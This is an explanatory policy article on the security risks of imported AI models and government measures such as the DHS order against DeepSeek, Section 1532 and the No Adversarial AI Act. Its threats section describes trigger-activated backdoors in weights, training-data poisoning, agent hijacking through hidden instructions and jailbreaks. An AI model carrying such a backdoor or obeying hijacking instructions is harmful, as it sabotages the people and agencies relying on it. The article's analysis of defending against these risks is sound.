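# Controlling the national-security risk of imported AI models: procurement rules, third-party review and trusted partners

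## What an imported AI model is and how it could harm national security

An imported AI model is a model developed under another country's jurisdiction, whether its user reaches it over the internet, rents it from a domestic company or downloads a copy. Governments and their contractors use such models to write software, search documents and answer questions, which gives a foreign product access to their data and some influence over their work. Foreign telephone equipment and antivirus software raised similar worries earlier. An AI model is harder to inspect than a telephone switch, because engineers can read the switch's source code, but the main part of a model is a very long list of numbers that nobody can read in the same way.

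The best-known dispute concerns Chinese models in the United States. American companies are turning to them to cut costs, as Cooper (2026) reported in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*. Many are open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files for anyone to download, run and modify. Most other countries depend on American models and usually reach them through servers that American companies run, so their governments face the same questions about American suppliers.

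### What the buyer receives

The main component of a model is its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each fragment of text, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Finding out how a model will behave requires running it or applying research methods that are still developing, because reading through the weights does not show this.

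Weights do nothing without software that loads them into memory, turns the user's text into numbers, carries out the calculation and turns the result back into text. Settings files specify how the model is laid out and how the software should present a user's message to it. The buyer often already has general-purpose software that can run the model, but a model with an unusual design may come with its own code.

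Kimi K2.5, for example, is available on Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish models. Its weights come in a format that holds only numbers, which is safer than an older format that could run a program when someone opened the file. However, the usual way to load the model is with a setting called "trust_remote_code", which lets Python files from the model's page run on the buyer's machine. One contributor has proposed a converted version of the tokenizer, the component that turns text into numbers, so that at least this part would no longer need the setting.

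With a hosted service, someone else runs the model. The buyer sends text through an app or a programming interface and gets answers back, but receives none of these files.

### One model, four routes

The simplest way to use a Kimi model is through Moonshot's own website or app, which sends everything the user types to Moonshot. Under Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since August 4, the company collects conversations, uploaded files, device identifiers and network addresses, and stores personal information inside China. It can process that information without consent when national security or an instruction from government authorities makes this necessary. Moonshot may also train models on conversations after removing identifying details. According to Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*, users can opt out by writing to customer support, and the company promises not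 to train on business customers' data. Privacy policies everywhere commonly include exceptions for legal demands, so the important question for a foreign government is which state can make those demands.

A second way to use an imported model is through a domestic company that hosts it. NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, offers Kimi K2.5 as a hosted service and tells users that it did not develop the model and does not own it. Databricks, an American data company, makes its customers responsible for complying with Moonshot's terms and warns that output may be inaccurate or offensive. The customer's text goes to an American firm, but that firm does not necessarily vouch for the model. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, models that Microsoft does not sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".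 Some hosts also need a contract with the developer. The licence for Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, whose terms customers might never see.

An agency can also download the files and run them on its own machines, which it can disconnect from the internet. No text then reaches Moonshot, and Moonshot cannot alter or recall the copy. The agency must secure the system itself, and a model of this size requires a lot of specialised hardware.

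The fourth route, the derivative model, is the hardest to see. Developers make one by further training or modifying another model, and often release it under a new name. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer intercepted the traffic between Cursor's program and its servers and found the Kimi name in it. Cursor then confirmed the connection. Its vice-president Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's technical report says the rest went to more training on data that was mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens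 the behaviour that earns high scores.

Composer 2's launch announcement did not contain the information a customer would have needed to apply a policy against Chinese models. One proposed remedy is a bill of materials, which lists a product's components, including any AI models and the models they were derived from.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, creates a looser tie because none of the original weights are copied. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling a model from the American company Anthropic, according to Just Security. A user on the Hugging Face page for K2.5 reported that the model's output gave its name as Claude, the name of Anthropic's model. That might be a trace of distillation, or it might only reflect how much text by and about Claude is on the internet.

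### Six threats

The first threat is that **data reaches a foreign state**. The most direct route is the developer's own app. Even data that isn't secret can be useful, since an official's questions over several months can reveal what a ministry is working on.

A model's files can contain **malicious code**, as other software can. A Python file that runs when the model loads could steal passwords or connect to an outside server. Security staff can read such a file and block its network access. The developer's app is also software on the user's device, and it sometimes requests broad access. Moonshot AI says that running its Kimi Claw feature locally may require permission to use storage, run in the background and control the device's accessibility services.

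A **backdoor in the weights** is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. For example, a coding model could write sound programs for most users but add a subtle flaw when a user's project mentions a certain defence system. The code supplied with the model would look clean, and ordinary tests would miss the backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger. The developer could plant a backdoor, but so might an outsider who gets poisoned text into the training data.

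**Ordinary weak security** can make a model dangerous even if nobody designed it to do harm. Many models now work as agents, taking actions such as editing files or sending messages on a user's behalf. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Models also write insecure code by mistake. Any criminal or intelligence service can exploit these weaknesses in a model from any country, but the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found them to be pronounced in Chinese models.

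Officials use **political slant** to mean that a model's answers follow a government's line on history, territory or current events. A copy on an American server keeps the slant it acquired in training. The damage would be gradual and would affect readers, analysts and search results more than computer systems.

**Loss of supply** is the threat that a government comes to rely on a model and then cannot get it. A vendor may change its terms or go bankrupt, or either country's government may forbid the sale. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open weights offer the best protection, since no vendor can withdraw a copy that a government already holds. Grogan's main example involves a domestic supplier. In February 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, which Anthropic challenged in court the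 following month. However, a stored copy becomes outdated, and the developer has no obligation to publish the next version.

| Threat | Developer's own app | Domestic host | Download | Derivative in another product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data reach a foreign state | Yes | Not in normal operation; **disputed** where the host has a contract with the developer | No, unless malicious code or a hijacked agent sends data out | Depends on who runs the product and where |
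| Malicious code in the files | Yes, in the app itself | Yes, but on the host's machines | Yes, on the buyer's machines | Yes, but mainly on the product maker's machines |
| Backdoor in the weights | Possible, though the developer can change answers without one | Possible; likelihood **disputed** | Possible; likelihood **disputed** | **Disputed**: further training may not remove it |
| Ordinary weak security | Yes | Yes; value of the host's filters **disputed** | Yes; value of local controls **disputed** | Yes; effect of further training **disputed** |
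| Political slant | Yes | Yes | Yes; **disputed** whether the buyer can train it out | **Disputed**: depends on the further training |
| Loss of supply | Yes | Yes, the host can drop the model | Not for the copy in hand | Yes, the maker can withdraw the product |

### Tampering, state influence and the law

These threats raise two concerns. The first is supply-chain risk, where a flaw or an act of sabotage gets into the product somewhere between training and delivery. A spy could be responsible, but so could a careless engineer or a thief who uploads a doctored copy under a trusted name. The second is state influence, where a government uses its authority over the developer to obtain data, shape answers or cut off customers. A backdoor that a ministry ordered would raise both concerns. The distinction still matters because an examiner can search a file for tampering but can't tell from it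 what a ministry may order next year.

State influence is easiest to show for political slant, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI openly require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". For data and sabotage, the public record mostly shows a power to compel help. Critics of Chinese suppliers usually cite Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to call for this help. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them faces up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the act amounts to a crime.

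In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, an early and broad reading of the law, Tanner (2017) argued that it moved Chinese citizens and companies from a defensive duty to help stop spies towards an active duty to help collect intelligence. The law gives them no explicit right to refuse and does not distinguish "obstruction" from simply failing to help. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government body, has also warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist intelligence work.

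Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, argued in 2024 for a narrower reading of Article 7. He doubts that its drafters meant to require active participation in gathering information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, the penalties are for obstruction, and the phrase "in accordance with law" may bring in other statutes, including the one that protects personal information. Article 11 also suggests that the subject is limited to foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security. Even so, Daum accepts that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services.

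Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether China's intelligence law applies to Chinese companies' operations abroad. The Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to American regulators, the Financial Times reported. Zhong Lun concluded that the law does not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questions the firm's independence because its managing partner holds a Communist Party post. It also points out that the London firm Clifford Chance, which wrote a second review, expressly stated that it was not giving an opinion on Chinese law. Carlsson (2025) disagrees with Zhong Lun in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, arguing that nothing in the law prevents it from covering a whole Chinese corporate group, so a parent company could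 instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate.

Carlsson and Tanner interpret one edit to the law differently. An earlier draft listed "enterprises" among those with a duty to help, but the final text has only "organisations". Tanner sees the change as a softening, though one of uncertain value. Carlsson thinks the drafters chose the vaguer word to avoid leaving anyone out.

The dispute over wording probably matters less than the attention it gets. Carlsson writes that the law mainly confirmed an existing practice, which rests on the party-state's power and on courts that offer little protection against it. Daum's concession supports this view. The question of overseas reach hardly arises for a company like Moonshot, which is based in Beijing and keeps its app users' data in China. It matters much more for a Chinese company's subsidiary in a place like Singapore.

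A government can have the power to compel companies to cooperate without ever having used it. In February 2019 the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman Geng Shuang said that China had not asked and would not ask companies to supply data stored in other countries by installing backdoors or breaking local laws, according to CGTN's *U.S. shall stop accusing China’s National Intelligence Law*. Foreign governments can do little to check this, and the assurance does not cover conversations that foreign users send to servers in China. A 2012 US congressional investigation of Huawei and its competitor ZTE found a potential for breaches of national security but did not conclude that any had occurred. Governments sometimes treat the power itself as sufficient reason to act. In 2024 the US Commerce Department prohibited the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law compelled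 cooperation with the intelligence services and the software had privileged access to users' machines. According to Just Security, the software's performance made no difference to the decision.

Buyers outside the United States face the same two questions about American suppliers. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows US authorities with the proper legal process to demand data that American companies hold, including on servers abroad. One difference is that American companies can fight intelligence demands in open court, and Tanner notes that several have done so. This may only partly reassure a foreign ministry that runs its work on an American hosted service.

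### Three controls and four positions

Governments have three main controls on these risks. The first is procurement rules, which bar certain suppliers from government purchases. In the United States, for example, orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA orders) can exclude a supplier from federal purchases, remove its products from federal systems, or both. The Department of Homeland Security used one against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2026 and extended it to third-party products developed with DeepSeek's technology, as Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reported. For the Defense Department, US Congress' *Guidance and Prohibition on Use of Certain Artificial Intelligence* requires the removal of "covered artificial intelligence". The Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology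 and services (ICTS) can also prohibit transactions by private companies. The second control is third-party review, in which a body independent of both maker and buyer examines a model, its software and its maker's practices. CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this when they jointly tested Kimi K3. The third is reliance on trusted partners, which are countries or companies that a government accepts as suppliers or fellow evaluators because of their laws, alliances or record. People disagree about which control should take priority, and they hold roughly four positions. Some would exclude models by country of origin. Others would test and inspect every model, whatever its origin. A third group would allow open-weight models and run them under local control, and a fourth would buy only from trusted partners or build models at home.

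## The first position: exclude models by country of origin

Supporters of exclusion want governments to refuse AI models from rival states without examining each one first. In the United States, the best-known supporters sit on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a bipartisan committee that investigates competition with China. In June 2025 its leaders and two senators introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would create a public list of AI from hostile countries. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said that government systems cannot run on "tools built to serve authoritarian interests". Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat, did not want hostile regimes to "embed their code in our most sensitive systems".

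### Why exclude before testing

The main argument is that the Chinese government can give Chinese developers orders. In an April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the committee called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". It argued that the company's app sends Americans' data to China and that the model censors its answers to comply with Chinese law. The argument applies even if DeepSeek's staff mean no harm, because an honest Chinese company has the same legal duties as a dishonest one and can receive a secret demand even after years of good behavior. Supporters therefore see little point in waiting for proof of sabotage, just as the Commerce Department did not wait for it before prohibiting Kaspersky's software.

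Supporters also argue that a clean inspection proves little, because an examiner who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has to guess. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency puts the chance that a model contains a backdoor at 5 percent, and that its tests catch one backdoor in five. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls only to about 4 percent. If the tests caught 95 percent of backdoors, the same result would bring it below 0.3 percent. In general, the remaining probability is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd), where p is the starting probability and d is the share of backdoors that the tests catch. The argument for exclusion is therefore strong while d is low and weakens as detection improves.

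Excluding a supplier costs least when few offices have started to use its products. The Federal Communications Commission put the cost of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks at almost $5 billion. Replacing a model is often easier than replacing network equipment, because many hosts offer models through similar programming interfaces. But an agency that has trained a model further on its own documents, or spent months adjusting other software to the way the model behaves, would have to repeat that work.

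The case for exclusion assumes that a decent substitute exists. Excluding a model makes sense if the expected loss from accepting it (the probability of harm multiplied by its size) exceeds what the buyer gives up by using the alternative. An American agency that handles personnel files can buy an American model, so it gives up some money and perhaps some convenience. A small country with no models of its own may have to give up more, and an office that only wants to summarise public weather reports has less to lose from accepting a foreign model. Supporters of exclusion could reply that many agencies lack the time and expertise to sort uses by risk, while any contracting officer can look up who made a product.

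### How the DeepSeek order came about

The main US instrument for excluding a supplier, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), grew out of the Kaspersky case. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directed agencies to stop using the company's products, and in 2018 Congress passed the act to give such decisions a regular procedure, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which brings together officials from the White House budget office, the security agencies and several other departments.

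Anyone inside or outside the government can start the procedure by referring a product or supplier to the Council, according to *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) on the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts. The Council reviews public and secret information and may recommend exclusion, removal or both. The supplier receives a notice and has 30 days to argue against the recommendation. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides whether to issue an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense decides for the military and the Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies. The supplier can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

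The order against DeepSeek followed this route. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on the Council's recommendation. The order is dated July 24, 2026, but the public learned of it only in October, when DHS published it in the Federal Register. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, gives June 26 as the date of Mullin's letter, which would make the delay longer. Before the order, each agency decided for itself whether to block DeepSeek, and some did.

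Civilian agencies had to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove the products they already had, including third-party products built with DeepSeek's technology. Stopping purchases included taking the companies' products off lists of approved equipment and out of online government shops. Bot Mutiny notes that the order excludes the civilian agencies' national security systems and the separate systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence. DHS encouraged agencies to watch their network traffic and keep better logs until they finished the removal.

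An agency that wanted to keep a DeepSeek product could ask for an exception "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". It needed a "compelling justification", such as damage to a critical part of its work, and could offer other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, approves or refuses requests in writing. *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an automatically written analysis from The Stochastic Parrot, counts from July 24 and puts the deadline at September 22, four weeks before the order was published in the Federal Register. Agencies presumably received the order in July and could act in time. A company that sold them a product containing DeepSeek and relied on the Federal Register would have learned of the exception only after the deadline.

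Under a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, contractors may not supply a prohibited product or use one in performing the contract, as the law firm PilieroMazza explains in *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. They must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months. If they find a prohibited product in their work, they must report it within three business days. They must also put the same duties into their subcontracts. An ongoing rewrite of the federal purchasing rules has moved the instructions for carrying out these orders to FAR 40.204-1, according to a document from OPM, the government's personnel agency.

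The clause doesn't define "use". After the first FASCSA order, the National Law Review pointed out that contractors have to guess what counts as prohibited use and whether they must report every use they discover. For AI, this uncertainty could matter every day. For example, a contractor's engineer working on a federal project might ask a DeepSeek chatbot to explain an error message, without putting any of its output into the product. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the engineer to stop, but it's unclear under the clause whether this is prohibited.

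### What evidence the order contains

DHS argued that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". Most of the risks it described come from DeepSeek's own servers and apps, so an agency could avoid them by running the published weights on a disconnected machine.

| DHS's concern | What it relates to | Does it apply to a disconnected copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state can gain access to company infrastructure | Hosted service | No |
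| Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information, and the company may track the user's device | Hosted service | No |
| Officials' prompts may carry sensitive data to China | App and hosted service | No |
| Security researchers found critical flaws in the iPhone app | App | No |
| "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" | Model files | Yes |

Only the last concern is about the model itself, and DHS offered little public support for it. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the only research DHS cited for the sentence about malware is a study of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure. The same analysis found that the order never uses the word "weights" or defines the DeepSeek "implementations" that third-party products must avoid. DHS also cited neither of two evaluations of DeepSeek models by the National Institute of Standards and Technology,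 the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The Council may have seen stronger evidence in secret, since the order refers to evidence that accompanied the Council's recommendation.

DHS cited DeepSeek's privacy policy and a report from the House select committee. These sources support its argument about data well, because DeepSeek acknowledges that it stores users' information in China.

The thin evidence on the weights matters little to someone who holds the first position, because their reason to exclude DeepSeek is the developer's legal situation, and nobody disputes that DeepSeek is in China. However, the same reasoning applies to every Chinese developer, and the order names only DeepSeek. An agency that removes DeepSeek may still use Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, unless another rule prohibits them. Johnson also observes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American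 models. The order follows neither a consistent rule about origin nor a published comparison of products.

### Section 1532: one company by name, others by discretion

Congress acted on military and intelligence systems before DHS dealt with civilian ones. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025. Section 6604 requires the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1532 sets more detailed rules for the Defense Department.

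The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as reproduced by AGORA, gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term includes any AI that DeepSeek developed, along with its successors. It also includes AI from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from companies connected to High Flyer. Contractors may not use this AI to perform a defence contract, but the restriction does not stop them from using DeepSeek in unrelated commercial business.

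A company counts as connected if High Flyer owns, funds or supports it, or holds at least 20 percent of it directly or indirectly. If High Flyer bought a fifth of a software company in Singapore, the Pentagon would have to remove that company's AI, even if other investors controlled the business. The words "funded by, or supported by" are even broader because they set no minimum. The text includes no method for measuring indirect ownership. If High Flyer owned half of a holding company that owned 40 percent of a developer, multiplying the two shares would give exactly 20 percent, but a lawyer could defend other methods.

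Other foreign developers come under a weaker rule. Within the same 30 days, the Secretary had to "consider issuing" guidance to exclude AI from a broader group of companies, if the Secretary decided that the AI posed a risk to national security. A company belongs to this group if it meets any of three conditions:

- It appears on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's list of companies that it links to China's military.
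- It has its legal home in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- One of those countries has ownership, control or influence over it that nobody has adequately limited.

Moonshot meets the second condition because it is a Beijing company, but the law does not require the Pentagon to remove Kimi. The Secretary can consider the matter and decide to do nothing, and contractors have no duty under this rule to stop using a company's AI unless the Secretary issues guidance. The Congressional Research Service summarised section 1532 as a prohibition on all AI systems from the covered countries, which is broader than the text.

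The Secretary can also grant waivers case by case, but only for scientific research, national-security testing, operations such as counterterrorism, and critical missions. Each waiver must include the steps the Secretary thinks necessary to reduce the risk. An exclusion rule with no waiver for testing would be self-defeating, since the Pentagon needs to study Chinese models to know what an opponent might do with them.

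### The No Adversarial AI Act

The select committee's bill would replace decisions about individual companies with a general list. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version on June 25, 2025, the same day as the House version. The bill covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025).

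The *No Adversarial AI Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would give the Federal Acquisition Security Council 60 days to list "any artificial intelligence that is produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The White House budget office would publish the list within 180 days of the law's enactment, and the Council would update it at least every 180 days after that. The Council already handles FASCSA cases, so the bill wouldn't need to create a new body. But Chinese developers release models constantly, and other people publish altered copies under new names, so a list updated twice a year would always be somewhat out of date.

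The owner of a listed product could get it removed by certifying that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it. The Council would then review and certify the claim, according to CongressDocket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*. This procedure clearly expresses the first position, because the owner has to prove where the product came from and gets no credit for its security. A Chinese model could stay on the list even after passing every available test, while a carelessly built American model would never be listed. The outcome for a mixed product such as Cursor's Composer 2, which an American company built on a Chinese base, would depend on how the Council interpreted "produced or developed".

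Sponsors and news outlets described the bill as a ban on federal use, as in SC Media's *Federal ban on adversarial AI sought by new bipartisan House bill*. The duty on agencies seems milder. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 4142 (119th) Bill Overview*, they would have to "review and consider" excluding or removing the AI. A public list might still have nearly the same effect as a ban, because few officials would want to explain why they had bought a product on it.

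Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 the House version was still with the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which had received it a year earlier. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (House Rules Committee, 2025) shows that Krishnamoorthi also tried a faster route in August 2025, offering the same list as an amendment to a larger bill, apparently the 2026 defence act. Section 1532 was narrower, naming DeepSeek and High Flyer and leaving other companies to the Secretary's judgement. The next defence bill, for the 2027 fiscal year, offers another opportunity. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

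### Other governments and American states

Several other governments restricted DeepSeek more than a year before DHS did. Most acted within weeks of January 2025, when the company's chatbot became popular around the world.

At the end of that month, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek, because of the danger to national information security. In early February, Australia's Department of Home Affairs directed federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices. Both governments used existing public-sector security rules, so they didn't need new legislation, and neither stopped private citizens from using the app.

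South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over its data collection and the risk of leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Its privacy regulator also had the app withdrawn from the country's app stores that month. New users could download it again in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. The regulator treated the company's data handling as a correctable fault. A rule based purely on origin gives a supplier no similar way to regain access, because a company cannot easily change its country of origin.

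The Czech government banned DeepSeek from state administration in July 2025 after a warning from its cyber-security agency, NÚKIB. The agency cited weak data protection and the powers of the Chinese state, much as DHS later did. But it made an exception for DeepSeek's open models if their code is available for inspection and they run locally without contacting the company's servers. This restriction fits the evidence better than the DHS order does, since the published case against DeepSeek mostly concerns its servers. But the exception leaves the state exposed to any backdoor in the weights, a risk that supporters of exclusion want to avoid.

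American states acted at about the same time. The governors of Texas, New York and Virginia used executive powers to restrict DeepSeek, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order of February 11, 2025, for example, bars state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek on government devices and contractors from doing so on equipment that the state owns or leases. It also bars everyone, including visitors using personal phones, from doing so over the state's wireless networks.

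Virginia's governor relied on a wider range of evidence than DHS did. Besides the risk that the Chinese government could see users' data, the order cited unencrypted transmission, weakness against jailbreaks and a failure to block harmful requests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. The last two are faults in the model's behaviour, so they would remain if the state hosted its own copy. Testers can also measure them in any model, which makes them an odd reason to exclude only one supplier.

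### Reaching private companies

The measures against DeepSeek apply to governments and the companies that work for them. The Korea Times notes that the DHS order does not stop an American bank or hospital from using DeepSeek. The government could reach private business most directly through the Commerce Department's ICTS rules. A 2019 executive order lets the department prohibit dealings in technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. The department's regulations already cover AI and machine learning.

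The department can use these powers to examine one supplier and prohibit its products, as it did with Kaspersky, or to write a rule for a whole class of technology, as it did for connected vehicles in January 2025. Modern cars exchange data with the internet and some can drive themselves, so officials worried that a Chinese or Russian supplier could collect information about drivers or interfere with the cars. The department asked for comments in March 2024, proposed a rule in September and completed it less than four months later.

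The rule covers hardware and software that connect a passenger car to outside networks, and software for automated driving. Starting with model year 2027, manufacturers may not import or sell cars containing such software from suppliers with a sufficient link to China or Russia. The ban on hardware starts with model year 2030, because replacing components takes longer. Carmakers must declare each year that they comply, and they can apply for permission to make a particular transaction that is otherwise prohibited. A company under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the United States even if it builds them there.

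A similar rule for AI would have to specify which models it covered, what link to China would bring a model under the rule, and when companies had to stop using those models. The department could begin with sensitive uses, such as agents that control electricity networks, and exempt ordinary office work. It could also require declarations from companies that host models for others, since a few large hosts are easier to supervise than millions of users.

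Two features of existing law would cause difficulty. First, the connected-vehicle rule exempts open-source software, defined as software whose human-readable source code is fully available for anyone to study, change and share. Published weights are free to download and modify, but humans can't read them. If Commerce copied the exemption into an AI rule, it might cover the most widely used Chinese models, and companies would certainly argue that it did. Second, the emergency-powers law behind the ICTS rules does not let the president restrict the import of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Whether model weights count as informational materials is an open legal question.

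A ban on private use would also cost more than a ban on federal use. Companies would lose the savings that drew them to Chinese models, even for uses that pose little danger to the country, such as sorting customer complaints. The case for exclusion is stronger for an electricity company than for a shoe shop, and a class rule can be written to distinguish between them.

### Acronis and Anthropic

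The government does not reserve exclusion for companies from rival states. The first public FASCSA order barred the intelligence agencies from buying from Acronis, a Swiss-based cyber-security company, and required them to remove its products. The order, which did not concern China or AI, took effect on July 11, 2025, appeared on SAM.gov on September 18 and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

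The public notice did not explain what Acronis had done wrong. According to the SAM.gov entry, as quoted in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, the reasons concern information the government gave the company in its earlier notice. Secrecy may protect an intelligence source, but it prevents anyone else from judging whether the evidence was good. The Acronis case suggests that the Council can act on something other than a supplier's official home country, but outsiders cannot tell whether it acted on a technical flaw, a foreign connection or some other concern.

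The Defense Department designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the department from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department relied partly on a separate section of the 2018 act that lets the head of a single agency exclude a supplier without going through the Council. *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, advised contractors to list all their uses of Anthropic's technology, check which were connected to defence contracts and prepare a replacement. Contractors would need the same inventory to comply with an order against a Chinese model.

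Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco blocked those before her, including one designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. In April the appeals court in Washington left a separate designation under the 2018 act in force while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Neither ruling finally decided whether Anthropic was a security risk.

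The case undercuts the view that exclusion is a purely technical safeguard, because the dispute was about what the customer could do with the product and nobody had found a hidden flaw. But the agency also had wide discretion, which it applied to a domestic company during a dispute. Supporters of the first position could argue that a rule based on a developer's legal home leaves officials less room to do this. Section 1532's broader category, for example, requires an official listing, a home in one of four countries or foreign influence from one of them, and Anthropic's contract terms meet none of those conditions.

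### The distillation advisory and China's objection

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI made another accusation against Chinese developers. Their joint advisory alleged that DeepSeek and five other companies in China had extracted "billions of tokens" (fragments of text, typically a short word or part of one) from leading American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called this malicious distillation and said it was done "likely with Chinese government awareness", Bot Mutiny reported. China has dismissed the accusations, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026).

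The advisory came more than six weeks after the date on the DeepSeek order, so it can't have been one of the reasons for it. If a Chinese company trained its model on Claude's answers, Anthropic may have lost something valuable, but that would not make the model more likely to steal a user's files. The advisory's claim about the Chinese government is more relevant to the first position. If officials knew of the extraction and let it continue, they would appear to be close to the companies, as supporters of exclusion have argued. But the agencies judged this only "likely", and awareness falls well short of an order to sabotage anything.

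China's government objected to the DHS order the day it was published. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, told reporters that China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and the politicising of trade and technology. She also promised to protect Chinese companies' rights and interests. Chan reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

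Mao's objection has some force against the claim that the models may contain malware, for which DHS published no direct evidence. It has less force against the rule that officials should not send their work to servers in China, which most governments would consider ordinary caution. Supporters can also point out that a government is free to choose its suppliers and that the order leaves private Americans free to use DeepSeek. That defence would fail if Commerce extended the ban to private business. By the same reasoning, American companies have little ground to complain when a foreign ministry refuses their models because US law could compel them to hand over the ministry's data.

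## The second position: test and inspect every model, whatever its origin

Supporters of review want governments to run the same tests on every model, American or foreign, and to use the results to decide which ones to buy or restrict. Daniel Remler made a detailed case for this in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article for Just Security. Remler led AI policy in a technology office at the US State Department and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He calls Chinese models a real threat but argues that a rush to ban them "is bound to fail".

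### Why test before restricting

A ban cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded to servers around the world, such as those of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on July 27, 2026. Remler also argues that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to companies and allied governments, and helps people who claim there is nothing to worry about. The DeepSeek order lacks such evidence about the model's weights.

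Remler thinks, on the evidence so far, that no Chinese model would come close to passing the tests. He wants the Commerce Department to use the results to write a rule under its ICTS powers that specifies which models, developers and uses it restricts. He believes such a rule would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. He may end up treating Chinese models much as the first position does, but he would have the government publish its evidence first.

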